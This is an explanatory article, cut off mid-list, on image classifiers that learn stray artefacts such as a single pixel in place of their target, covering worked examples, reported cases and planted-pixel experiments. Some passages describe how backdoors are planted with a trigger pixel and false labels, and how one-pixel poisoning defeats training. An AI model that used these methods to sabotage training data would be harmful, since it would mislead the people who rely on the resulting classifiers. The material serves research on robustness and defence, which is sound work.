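# When an image classifier learns a stray pixel artefact instead of its target

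## What it means for a classifier to learn the wrong feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled example pictures instead of getting them from a programmer. The target is the object or property that a classifier's builders want it to recognise.

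Training pictures sometimes contain a second clue to their class besides the target. If the pictures of one class were made differently, for example by pasting in an object or generating the scene with software, that process may leave a trace in the files, and the trace may separate the classes as well as the target does. A network trained on those files can learn to detect the trace instead of the target. It then scores almost perfectly on test pictures made the same way but fails on ordinary photographs.

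### What training optimises

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour photograph has three values for each pixel. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on sabotaged networks, describes the network in the standard way, as a function F with a large set of adjustable numbers Θ, its parameters. The function turns the pixel values into a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the output. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple non-linear function.

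Training means choosing Θ. The trainer supplies images x₁, x₂ and so on with their correct labels z₁, z₂ and so on, plus a loss function L, which gives a large number when the network's output is far from the label and a small one when it is close. The training software then looks for

Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ),

that is, the parameters with the smallest total loss over the training images. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the software uses heuristics that bring the loss down.

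The formula contains pixels, labels and parameters, but not the target. The label "tank" enters as a class number, and no term in the sum picks out the pixels that show a tank. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make this precise for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and measure its usefulness by the average of y·f(x). In their simplified model of training, usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects the loss, so any other pattern that predicts the label as well as ears and a tail do affects the loss in the same way.

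"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough for an ordinary classifier to put each one in a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so the new dataset looked mislabelled to a person. A network trained on it still reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. This shows that training can succeed without any evidence a person would recognise. It doesn't show that a network will learn a stray export mark instead of the target, because the faint patterns in the altered photographs also predict the class of ordinary photographs, and an export mark does not.

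### Two thousand photographs

Suppose a team has 2,000 photographs, none of which shows the target. An editor pastes the target into 1,000 of them and exports the results. The other 1,000 go into the dataset unedited. A bug in the export step leaves one white pixel at the same place near the corner of every file it writes. In the unedited photographs, the pixel at that position is never white. Nobody notices, since each picture has millions of pixels.

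The team randomly splits the files into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. The 400 are the held-out test set, labelled images kept out of training and used only to measure accuracy. The rule "white pixel means target" classifies all 1,600 training files and all 400 test files correctly. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, a feature f that is +1 when the pixel is white and −1 when it isn't has a usefulness of exactly 1 over the 2,000 files, the maximum possible.

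The loss does not favour the target over the pixel. The most common loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for each image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on every image, its loss is about 0.01 per image, whether it follows the pixel or recognises the target.

Then the team takes 200 new photographs, half of them with the target in view. These files never pass through the export step, so none has the white pixel, and the rule labels all 200 "no target". It is right on 100 of them, an accuracy of 50%. Its loss is about 0.01 on each photograph without the target and 4.6 on each photograph with it. The average is near 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving the target a 50% probability.

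The 50% accuracy depends on how many of the new photographs show the target. If only 10 of the 200 had shown it, the same rule would have scored 95% while missing every target. So anyone testing for this fault has to count missed targets separately rather than rely on overall accuracy.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

The white pixel is an artefact, a trace of how an image was made that has no bearing on the target. It comes from the production pipeline, the steps that turn a source picture into a training file: capture, editing, resizing, compression and export. The 1,000 edited files are synthetic images, meaning training images that are wholly or partly composited, rendered or produced with a generative model.

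An artefact is hard to define from the data alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts a label and an attribute as an artefact when the attribute changes the probability of the label, so that P(label | attribute) differs from P(label). The white pixel meets this definition because it raises the probability of "target" from 0.5 to 1, but so does the pasted object that the classifier is supposed to detect. The definition can therefore find candidates, but deciding which of them are artefacts requires information from outside the data.

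Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* that a person has to judge whether a feature is the wrong one. In a public set of lemon photographs graded for quality, they found that close-up shots tended to be labelled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality". No statistic computed from those photographs shows that zoom is irrelevant to a lemon's condition, but a person knows this from general knowledge of lemons and cameras.

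A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the classifier is used. An artefact in the files makes a shortcut possible, but a given network may or may not learn it. *UNMASK* also distinguishes available shortcuts from learned ones, with one set for the attributes that correlate with the label and a smaller set for those the trained model relies on. A real network trained on the 2,000 files might depend on the pixel, the pasted object or both, though training tends to favour a small mark that never varies. The example assumes that the network depends only on the pixel, to keep the arithmetic simple.

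### Why a random split cannot reveal the fault

People split data at random so that the training and test sets will resemble each other, and in the example they do. Roughly half of the 400 test files came out of the export step, and every one of those has the white pixel and the label "target". Every other possible split of the 2,000 files would give the same score of 400 out of 400, so averaging over many splits wouldn't reveal the problem. Nor would collecting two million files from the same pipeline.

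The perfect score correctly measures how well the rule works on files that this pipeline makes. But the team wanted to know how well it works on photographs from a camera, and they can't learn that from this dataset. Every picture with the target also has the mark, so no test picture can show whether the classifier is responding to the target or the mark.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the same thing with a toy problem. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, location, and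 the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A network using any of these rules would do equally well on test images from the same source as the training images, so its test score wouldn't show which rule it had learned.

They therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data and fails on data from a different one. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) expresses this failure in terms of loss. The shortcut solution performs well on the training distribution, but on another distribution its loss is far higher than the intended solution's. In the example, the loss on the camera photographs would be about 2.3 for the shortcut and 0.01 for the intended solution, if the intended solution stays as accurate there as it was on the edited files.

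Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the reported accuracy overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. They add that the problem has too many names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, and that the research communities using these names mostly cite their own members. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

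One way to look beyond the score is to use a saliency map (also called a heatmap or attribution map), which highlights the pixels or regions credited with a model's prediction. For a network that follows the white pixel, a good map would highlight one spot near the corner and not the pasted object. Some shortcuts, such as the zoom level of the lemon photographs, have no specific spot to highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also cites work in which networks use image cues that are not obvious to people, so a person could look at the highlighted region and find nothing wrong.

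### Overfitting, adversarial examples and backdoors

Three other faults of neural networks can be confused with this one. The most familiar is overfitting, in which a classifier learns details of individual training images that do not recur even in fresh images from the same source. The crudest case is a lookup table that stores all 1,600 training files with their labels and guesses on anything else. The table below compares the lookup table's expected scores with those of the pixel rule and a perfect detector of the target.

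| Rule | 1,600 training files | 400 held-out files | 200 camera photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, otherwise guessing | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| White pixel means target | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Perfect detector of the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Testing on held-out images can reveal that a classifier has memorised its training set, but not that it relies on a stray pixel artefact if the held-out images contain the same artefact. A well-known story about a military network trained to find camouflaged tanks illustrates the difference. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay tracing the story's many versions, concludes that it probably never happened, but the version the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008 is still a sound example. The researchers train the network on 100 of their 200 photographs, and it then classifies the other 100 correctly. This rules out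 memorisation, but not the possibility that the network is only telling cloudy days from sunny ones. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the empty-forest photographs on sunny ones, and in the Pentagon's own tests the network does no better than chance.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody alters after training to make a model go wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) produced such inputs by searching for a barely perceptible change that maximised the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as small but deliberately worst-case. The weakness has persisted despite a decade of work on defences, to judge by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). In the example of the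 2,000 photographs, by contrast, nobody alters the 200 camera pictures, and the classifier still fails on them.

Learning the wrong feature can also make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. If someone paints the one pixel white in a camera photograph without the target, the pixel rule's output flips to "target". Anybody who knows about the export bug could easily make such an adversarial example, and it would also work on any other network that had learned the pixel from the same files. Ilyas and colleagues similarly explain that a change computed for one network often fools another because separately trained networks are likely to learn similar features.

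A backdoor is closer still, since it also relies on a mark in the training images, but an attacker plants the mark. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, which is almost exactly the export bug. They added marked copies of some images to the training data with false labels, such as a 1 labelled 5. The resulting networks classified ordinary digits about as well as a clean network, with an error rate at most 0.17 percentage points higher. They gave marked digits the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time.

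So the backdoored network fails only on marked images, whereas the network in the example works only on marked images. The difference probably comes from the unmarked training images. In the digit data, these came from all ten classes and had correct labels, so a network had to learn the digits to classify them. In the 2,000 photographs, the pixel alone is enough to predict every label. Both networks pass a held-out test, because the backdoored network's test images lack the mark and the other network's test images have it.

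NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor requires control of both the training data and the test data, whereas an export bug requires no attacker. This difference in who made the mark and why may not be visible in the pixels. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature already in the data. They pasted computer-generated hats on to cats in a large photo collection without changing the labels, and afterwards adding a hat to other pictures pushed the network's output towards "cat". In the same collection, without any tampering, a tennis ball already worked as a trigger for the class "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues, with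 examples from downloaded networks, that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

A team that found the white pixel in its 1,000 edited files could not tell from the files alone whether a bug or a saboteur had put it there. The team would have to inspect the export software.

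## Reported cases, from folklore to first-hand accounts

The 2,000 photographs with a white pixel are an invented example, but there are many reports of real classifiers that learned the wrong feature. Some are much easier to check than others. The most famous, about the tanks, has no traceable source. Others come from people who worked on the classifier or its data, and a few come with published measurements.

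### The tank story

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected versions of the tank story from the early 1990s to 2017. They contradict each other on almost every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In the one the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks were photographed on sunny days, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. Some versions cite a source, but it is always another fairly recent retelling.

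The earliest trace is a recollection that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin sent to Yudkowsky in 2013. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin didn't claim that anyone had checked this. Branwen suspects that as people repeated the suggestion, they began to report it as a result.

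Branwen also guesses that the network was one Laveen Kanal and a colleague built in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report that Kanal co-wrote describes preparing such photographs with a Laplacian filter. In its usual form, this filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. Brightening every pixel by 50 adds 200 to the neighbours' sum and 200 to the amount subtracted, so the filtered image doesn't change. If this was the network Fredkin heard about, it's hard to see how it could have relied on overall brightness.

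Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, later recreated the story deliberately. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. When they ranked 30 of the training pictures by the classifier's confidence that each showed a tank, the tanks and forests separated perfectly. The separation disappeared when they ranked 30 pictures from a collection in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked.

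Their post gives no accuracy figures and promotes the company's own method for finding alternative features. Still, it is reasonable evidence that a modern network can fail as the story describes if somebody builds the dataset to make it fail, though not that anyone has built such a dataset by accident. The similar story about a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow also comes from researchers who deliberately trained a bad classifier.

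### Accounts from the people involved

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a story about a friend in Italy in *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in January 2011. The friend had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that in one of the lower corners, one set had single whole notes and the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

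This is better evidence than the tank story, because Minsky found the clue himself and knew the person who had trained the machine. But his memory was not exact. He puts the notes in the left corner and then in the right one, and he only thinks that the quarter notes were the students'. He also doesn't mention anyone covering the corner and running the perceptron again, so the clue was certainly available, but it's less certain that the perceptron used it. In the same interview he tells the tank story as fact, without names or dates, and says the two rolls of film had come out differently when developed.

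Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described a mistake in one of his own projects in an account quoted by Branwen. The project aimed to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were stored in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map showed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects.

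Dietterich wrote that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book" and advised randomising even without knowing what needs controlling for. He gave no accuracy figures and didn't describe a test on specimens without bubbles, so the saliency map is the only evidence for what the classifier was using. *Fine-Grained Recognition for Arthropod Field Surveys* (Lin, Larios and Lytle, 2011) describes an insect image collection called EPT54. The number in the name matches his 54 classes, but nothing confirms that these are the photographs with the bubbles.

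The bubbles were an artefact, like the white pixel, but there seems to be no published first-hand account of a highlighting tool exposing a stray pixel in a hand-edited training set.

The closest reported case involving artificial tank pictures is only a warning sign. Longford (2018), in *Experiments in Synthetic Data*, describes how Forensic Architecture, a group that investigates human rights violations, made pictures of tanks with 3D software. He ran real and rendered pictures through a network trained on ordinary photographs and plotted its outputs. The outputs for tanks rendered against bare ground and sky differed slightly but systematically from those for real tanks, which he thought might indicate an artificial bias. The difference was smaller for tanks rendered in more detailed surroundings. A classifier trained on the rendered pictures could have learned this difference, but nobody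 had yet trained one.

The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, asked entrants in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to identify the species of fish in photographs from cameras on fishing boats. Shperber (2017) recalls in *What I’ve learned from Kaggle’s fisheries competition* that entrants could reach about 99% accuracy on their own held-out photographs with VGG, a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They did much worse on Kaggle's test photographs, apparently because the boat predicted the species. When Shperber and his partner kept all the photographs from one boat for testing, their accuracy fell from 99% to hardly better than guessing.

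Another competitor described the same experience in *Feedback on the nc-fish Kaggle competition* (2017). The training photographs showed only a few boats, and the network tended to learn the boat more than the fish. This didn't matter in the first stage of the contest, which had 1,000 test photographs of the same boats. The second stage included new boats, and this competitor dropped from 91st to 321st out of 391.

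The leading scores also got much worse. Kaggle used log loss, the average cross-entropy over the test photographs, and Shperber reports that the best result rose from about 0.2 before the second stage to 1.06 after it. A loss of 0.2 is equivalent to giving the correct species a probability of 82% on every photograph, and a loss of 1.06 is equivalent to giving it about 35%. The comparison is rough, because only around 300 of the 2,300 entrants submitted anything in the second stage.

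Shperber also says that many photographs from the same boat were nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training photographs into the test set. Some of the 99% could therefore have come from memorising particular scenes rather than recognising the boat. Holding out a whole boat removes both the near-copies and the familiar boat, so we can't tell from the drop how much each contributed.

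### Cases with measurements

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found a much less visible clue. They wanted a network to learn about objects without human labels, so they cut two small squares from the same photograph and trained the network to identify which of eight positions the second had relative to the first, such as above or to the left. They expected this to require recognising objects and their parts.

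The researchers knew there might be easier solutions and tried to prevent them. The squares were 96 pixels wide, with a gap of 48 pixels between them so that textures wouldn't continue from one to the other. They also shifted each square randomly by up to 7 pixels, because a long line running through both squares could have revealed the answer.

The network also used an effect of the camera lens. A lens focuses different colours differently, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture. This leaves a faint separation of green and magenta that varies across the picture. A network that detects the separation can work out where each square came from, and therefore the squares' relative position. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked up which squares the network treated as similar. Some squares matched others from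 the same place in different photographs, regardless of what they showed.

To check the explanation, they trained a network to predict a square's absolute position in a photograph. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best photographs exaggerates the difference, and the network can also infer a square's position from its contents, since sky is usually at the top.

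A second measurement is therefore more informative. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the researchers computed k = (2g − r − b)/6 and subtracted k times (−1, 2, −1). A greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100) has k = 20 and becomes (120, 120, 120), a neutral grey. People could barely see the change, but it raised the network's error on the best 10% of photographs to 0.321, removing more than half of its advantage over the centre guess.

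*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in an industrial project with Procter & Gamble. The task was to tell apart shampoo bottles from two manufacturers that differed only in how a batch code was printed, which even trained experts found hard to see. In the original dataset, each manufacturer's bottles were photographed with a separate set of cameras, so a network could get every training label right by recognising the camera.

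The team then recreated the problem under controlled conditions. Four people took 3,090 new photographs in the same room with five models of phone, and each person photographed equal numbers of bottles from each manufacturer with each phone. The team restored the link between phone and manufacturer by leaving some photographs out. One training set had only iPhone and Samsung photographs of the first manufacturer's bottles and only Huawei and Redmi photographs of the second's.

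On test photographs without the link between phone and manufacturer, ResNet34, a standard network, scored 97.4% after training on the full set and 50.5% after training on the linked set. The version trained on the linked set assigned every iPhone and Samsung photograph to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi photograph to the second. Four other networks trained on the linked set scored between 50.5% and 57.3%. ResNet34 still scored 95.7% after training on only the iPhone and Samsung photographs of both manufacturers' bottles, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the drop.

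Jackson and colleagues also tried to find out how the networks recognised the phones. Given a random 32-by-32-pixel piece of a 1,024-by-1,024 photograph, the five networks identified the phone correctly between 66.5% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On average, accuracy didn't depend on which part of the photograph the piece came from. The team thinks the most likely cause is the phones' own image processing, such as sharpening and compression, but doesn't consider this proven.

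### How often it happens

Branwen accepts that such failures happen, but he doesn't think they are a "particularly serious or common problem". If they were, he argues, people could point to many deployed systems that a biased dataset had made useless, and wouldn't need a story about tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites Torralba and Efros (2011), in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when tested on a different image collection, a large drop but not a total failure. Branwen also mentions that an older method relied on a copyright tag in some horse photographs, while a neural network used the horse.

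Branwen also argues from ordinary practice. Teams usually start with a network already trained on a large and varied collection of photographs. They also vary brightness and colour at random during training, and they can look at heatmaps before deploying anything. He thinks a network trained this way would be very unlikely to make the exact mistake in the tank story.

He may be right about overall brightness, but the bottle photographs suggest that these habits don't protect against finer traces. All five networks had first learned from a large photograph collection, yet they still relied on traces of the phone. When Jackson and colleagues randomly varied hue, saturation, contrast and brightness in training, the networks could still identify the phone in 76.8% to 99.8% of test photographs. A heatmap might not have helped much either, because the clue covered the whole photograph. Torralba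 and Efros measured a drop between two general collections, so their result doesn't show what happens when a team produces each class in a different way.

The evidence from deployed systems is weaker. Branwen's own list includes a test by Winkler and colleagues (2019) of a commercial skin cancer classifier. They compared photographs of the same lesions with and without the purple marker that doctors sometimes use to highlight them, and found that the classifier was more likely to call a marked lesion malignant. Branwen replies that relying on the marker could be useful, since a doctor's concern is information about the lesion. I think that depends on who uses the classifier. If patients photograph lesions that no doctor has seen or marked, a classifier that relies on the marker could miss cancers.

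Other reports are only a sentence or two long. In 2017 Dan Piponi described an example from his work where hospitals specialised in different injuries and a network used annotations on the X-rays to identify the hospital. In *Insect plant associations undermining computer vision recommendations*, a thread on the forum of the species identification app iNaturalist, a user suggests that the app's classifier has learned to associate a tiny orange blur on a plant with milkweed species. This explanation of the app's mistakes is plausible but untested. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues write in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* that dangerous faults in image classifiers are "often discovered after deployment", but this is a general remark rather than a count.

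None of these reports describes a deployed system that a stray clue made useless, so none meets Branwen's challenge in its strict form. But I wouldn't expect many such cases to become public even if they were common, because a company that finds this fault in its product can fix it quietly and has little reason to write about it. Some faults may also go unnoticed because testing on a random split doesn't expose them. Minsky found the notes by looking through the pages, Dietterich needed a saliency map, and the fisheries entrants needed boats that the network hadn't seen.

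The number of published cases is very weak evidence of how common the fault is. Ten published cases could come from 1,000 projects if 10% had the fault and a tenth of those became public, or from 100,000 projects if 1% had the fault and a hundredth of those became public. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to choose a sample of projects without knowing which ones had problems, and test every classifier on photographs from outside its own pipeline.

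## Experiments that plant a pixel or small mark in training images

In most reported cases, people worked out afterwards what a classifier had probably been using. Researchers can remove much of this doubt by planting a mark in the training images, because they then know exactly where it is and which images carry it. They can test the trained network in three ways. In a congruent test, the mark appears with the same class as in training. In an incongruent test, it appears on images of a different class, and in a neutral test it is absent. A network that uses only the mark scores 100% on the congruent test, 0% on the incongruent test and no better than chance on the neutral test.

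Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten equally sized classes, such as airplanes, cars and frogs. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 10%.

### One pixel in one class

Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, chose one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every CIFAR-10 training image of an airplane. This changed at most one of the 3,072 numbers that make up each image. They left the other nine classes and all the labels unchanged.

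The University of Fribourg team meant this as a warning about backdoors in public datasets. The altered dataset also resembles the 2,000 photographs with the export bug, except that nine of its classes have no mark, so a network still has to learn what cars and frogs look like to tell them apart.

For one of their six networks, Alberti and colleagues plotted accuracy during training with and without the mark. The curves were almost identical, even on held-out images, because the held-out airplanes had the mark too. They then took the mark off the airplanes and put it on the cars, and did the same with two classes of SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits. The table gives the percentage of newly marked images that each network misclassified, next to the error of the same network trained on the original images.

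| Network | CIFAR-10, original training | CIFAR-10, marked training | SVHN, original training | SVHN, marked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small custom network | 28.7% | 87.2% | 12.9% | 91.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 83.7% | 5.5% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | 5.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.8% | 42.4% | 3.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-18, adapted to small images | 4.7% | 74.1% | 3.9% | 89.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 60.7% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

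Although the networks had trained on thousands of correctly labelled cars, changing one blue value still made most of them misclassify most cars. ResNet-18 was the exception. Alberti and colleagues attribute this to its design for images larger than 32 by 32, which they also blame for its poor ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, ResNet-18 also resisted the mark on SVHN, where its ordinary error was a normal 3.6%, so the explanation is uncertain.

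Schlegel's magazine article about the experiment, *A single pixel to fool an algorithm*, describes dogs and ships instead of airplanes and cars. It reports that five of the six networks classified more than 70% of the marked ships as dogs. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 results, only four networks misclassified more than 70% of the marked cars.

### One pixel in every class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel per image in all ten classes. The pixel's position and colour were the same for every image in a class and different for each class. The researchers wanted to protect personal photographs from people who train networks on them without permission, since a network trained on the altered photographs would learn the pixels and be useless on anything else.

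A search picks the pixel's position and colour for each class. It considers 8,192 candidates, combining all 1,024 positions with the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each at zero or full strength. For each candidate, it measures the distance between the new colour and the existing pixel in every image of the class by adding up the differences in red, green and blue. It then divides the average of these distances by their variance and chooses the candidate with the highest result.

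Suppose one candidate changes the pixel by 0.9 on average with a variance of 0.01, and another changes it by 1.2 with a variance of 0.1. Their scores are 90 and 12, so the search picks the first, whose change is smaller on average but much more consistent. The search takes about 30 seconds for the whole dataset and doesn't involve training a network.

ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified nearly all of them correctly but scored only 15.56% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.01% when trained on the original images. Five other networks trained on the altered images scored between 11.45% and 22.19%.

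To check what the network was using, Wu and colleagues took the change they had made to each training image and applied it to a different image. ResNet-18 trained on the changed images gave the label of the image the change came from 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82% when trained on the original images. The test may understate the network's reliance on the pixel, because adding the same change to a different image usually produces a different colour from the one in training.

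The search gives this mark an advantage that an accidental artefact wouldn't have. When Wu and colleagues chose each class's position and colour at random, ResNet-18's accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. This average is probably a better guide to a stray pixel's effect, and it is still 43 points lower than the accuracy after training on the original images.

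Fixing the pixel's position reduced accuracy more than fixing its colour. Accuracy on unaltered images was 46.22% when the position was fixed for each class but the colour was random, and 85.34% when the colour was fixed but the position varied. A bug that writes to the same place in every file is therefore more dangerous than one that scatters pixels of the same colour.

### What augmentation and adversarial training did

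Augmentation means changing the training images at random so that a network doesn't depend on their incidental details. Wu and colleagues' ordinary training included random cropping and mirroring, which move the pixel around, but ResNet-18 still learned it. They also tried three stronger kinds of augmentation: Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; Cutout, which blanks out a random square; and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

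Adversarial training makes an adversarial version of each training image and trains the network to classify it correctly. In the main version of this test, no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images. The third column is for training images protected by an older method that adds faint noise to the whole image, and the fourth is for training images with both the noise and the pixel.

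| Training method | Original images | One pixel | Faint noise | Noise and pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% | 16.67% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 33.13% | 38.18% | 23.23% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 25.83% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 51.66% | 39.62% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% | 36.26% | 33.85% |
| Adversarial | 82.72% | 11.08% | 83.02% | 10.61% |

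Adversarial training completely removed the effect of the noise but did not reduce the effect of the pixel. A change of 8 out of 255 can cancel faint noise but can't hide a pixel that has gone from dark grey to white. Cutout helped much more against the pixel than against the noise, because its square sometimes covers the pixel but leaves most of the noise visible. None of the methods worked well when both marks were present, which is worrying because the pipeline that produces real data can easily leave more than one trace.

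Wu and colleagues also tried adversarial training with a limit on the total change to the image instead of the change to each value. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, for a total of √3, or about 1.73. Accuracy on unaltered images was 43.26% with a limit of 0.5 and 50.29% with a limit of 1. With a limit of 2, large enough to erase any single pixel, it was 73.70%, about the same as the 73.45% this training gave on the original images. So the method can remove the shortcut, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 20 points.

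### The location of a pixel, for networks and people

Two years earlier, psychologists at the University of Bristol had planted single pixels in images to test whether convolutional networks recognise objects mostly by shape, as people do. These networks, which include VGG and ResNet, slide small filters across the image. In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers used simulations on modified CIFAR-10 images to argue that the networks lack this human preference for shape.

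Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) give the fuller account in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour varied slightly around an average for each class, so it was less regular than the one Wu and colleagues used. They used two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web.

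VGG-16 and ResNet-101 were both nearly perfect on the congruent test. On the incongruent test, where each image had a pixel typical of another class, their accuracy was at or below chance. On the neutral test it was close to chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. Pretraining on ImageNet did not prevent either network from relying on the pixel.

Training first on unmarked images of the same ten classes did not stop a network from relying on the pixel either. In another experiment, VGG-16 reached almost 90% accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 images, then trained on the same images with the pixel added. Its accuracy fell to 0% on the incongruent test and to near chance on unmarked images. Wu and colleagues similarly found that ResNet-18 learned to rely on their pixel even after training on clean CIFAR-10 images.

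Malhotra and colleagues also marked only three of the ten classes. VGG-16 classified the seven unmarked classes with nearly 90% accuracy, so it must have been using the content of those images. But for the three marked classes, accuracy fell from nearly 100% with the pixel to below chance without it. The network had probably learned that an image without a pixel belonged to one of the other seven classes. A dataset with synthetic images in some classes and ordinary photographs in the rest could produce the same error.

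Malhotra and colleagues stopped the networks from using the pixel by replacing VGG-16's first layer with fixed filters that respond to edges, modelled on cells in the visual cortex. Accuracy was then about the same on all three tests, but on ordinary CIFAR-10 images it fell from around 95% to around 70%. They acknowledge that networks could still learn to use a mark large enough to pass through the filters.

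These experiments did not test people on the pixel. A later study, *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), tested human participants with features that were easy to see and highly predictive of the category. The participants relied on shape or overall colour and struggled to learn the other features. Even after being told what to look for, they could not learn to classify the objects by the location of a patch. The researchers suggest that people may have trouble learning which feature goes with which category, not just noticing the feature. A person looking through a training set could therefore miss an easily visible clue that a network would learn.

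### When only some images carry the mark

In most of these experiments the mark predicts the label perfectly. A real artefact may be less reliable, for example if an editor used the faulty export setting for only some of the images.

Malhotra and colleagues tested this by leaving the pixel out of some of VGG-16's training images. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, the network classified about 70% of unmarked test images correctly, compared with about 90% after training without any marks. Its accuracy rose as they marked fewer training images but was still below normal when 70% had the pixel. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small to discourage overfitting, made the results on unmarked images worse.

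Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, marked only 30% of the images. They trained networks on every possible pair of CIFAR-10 classes, 45 pairs in all, with 4,500 training images per class. They also compared two very different marks:

- The local mark was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other.
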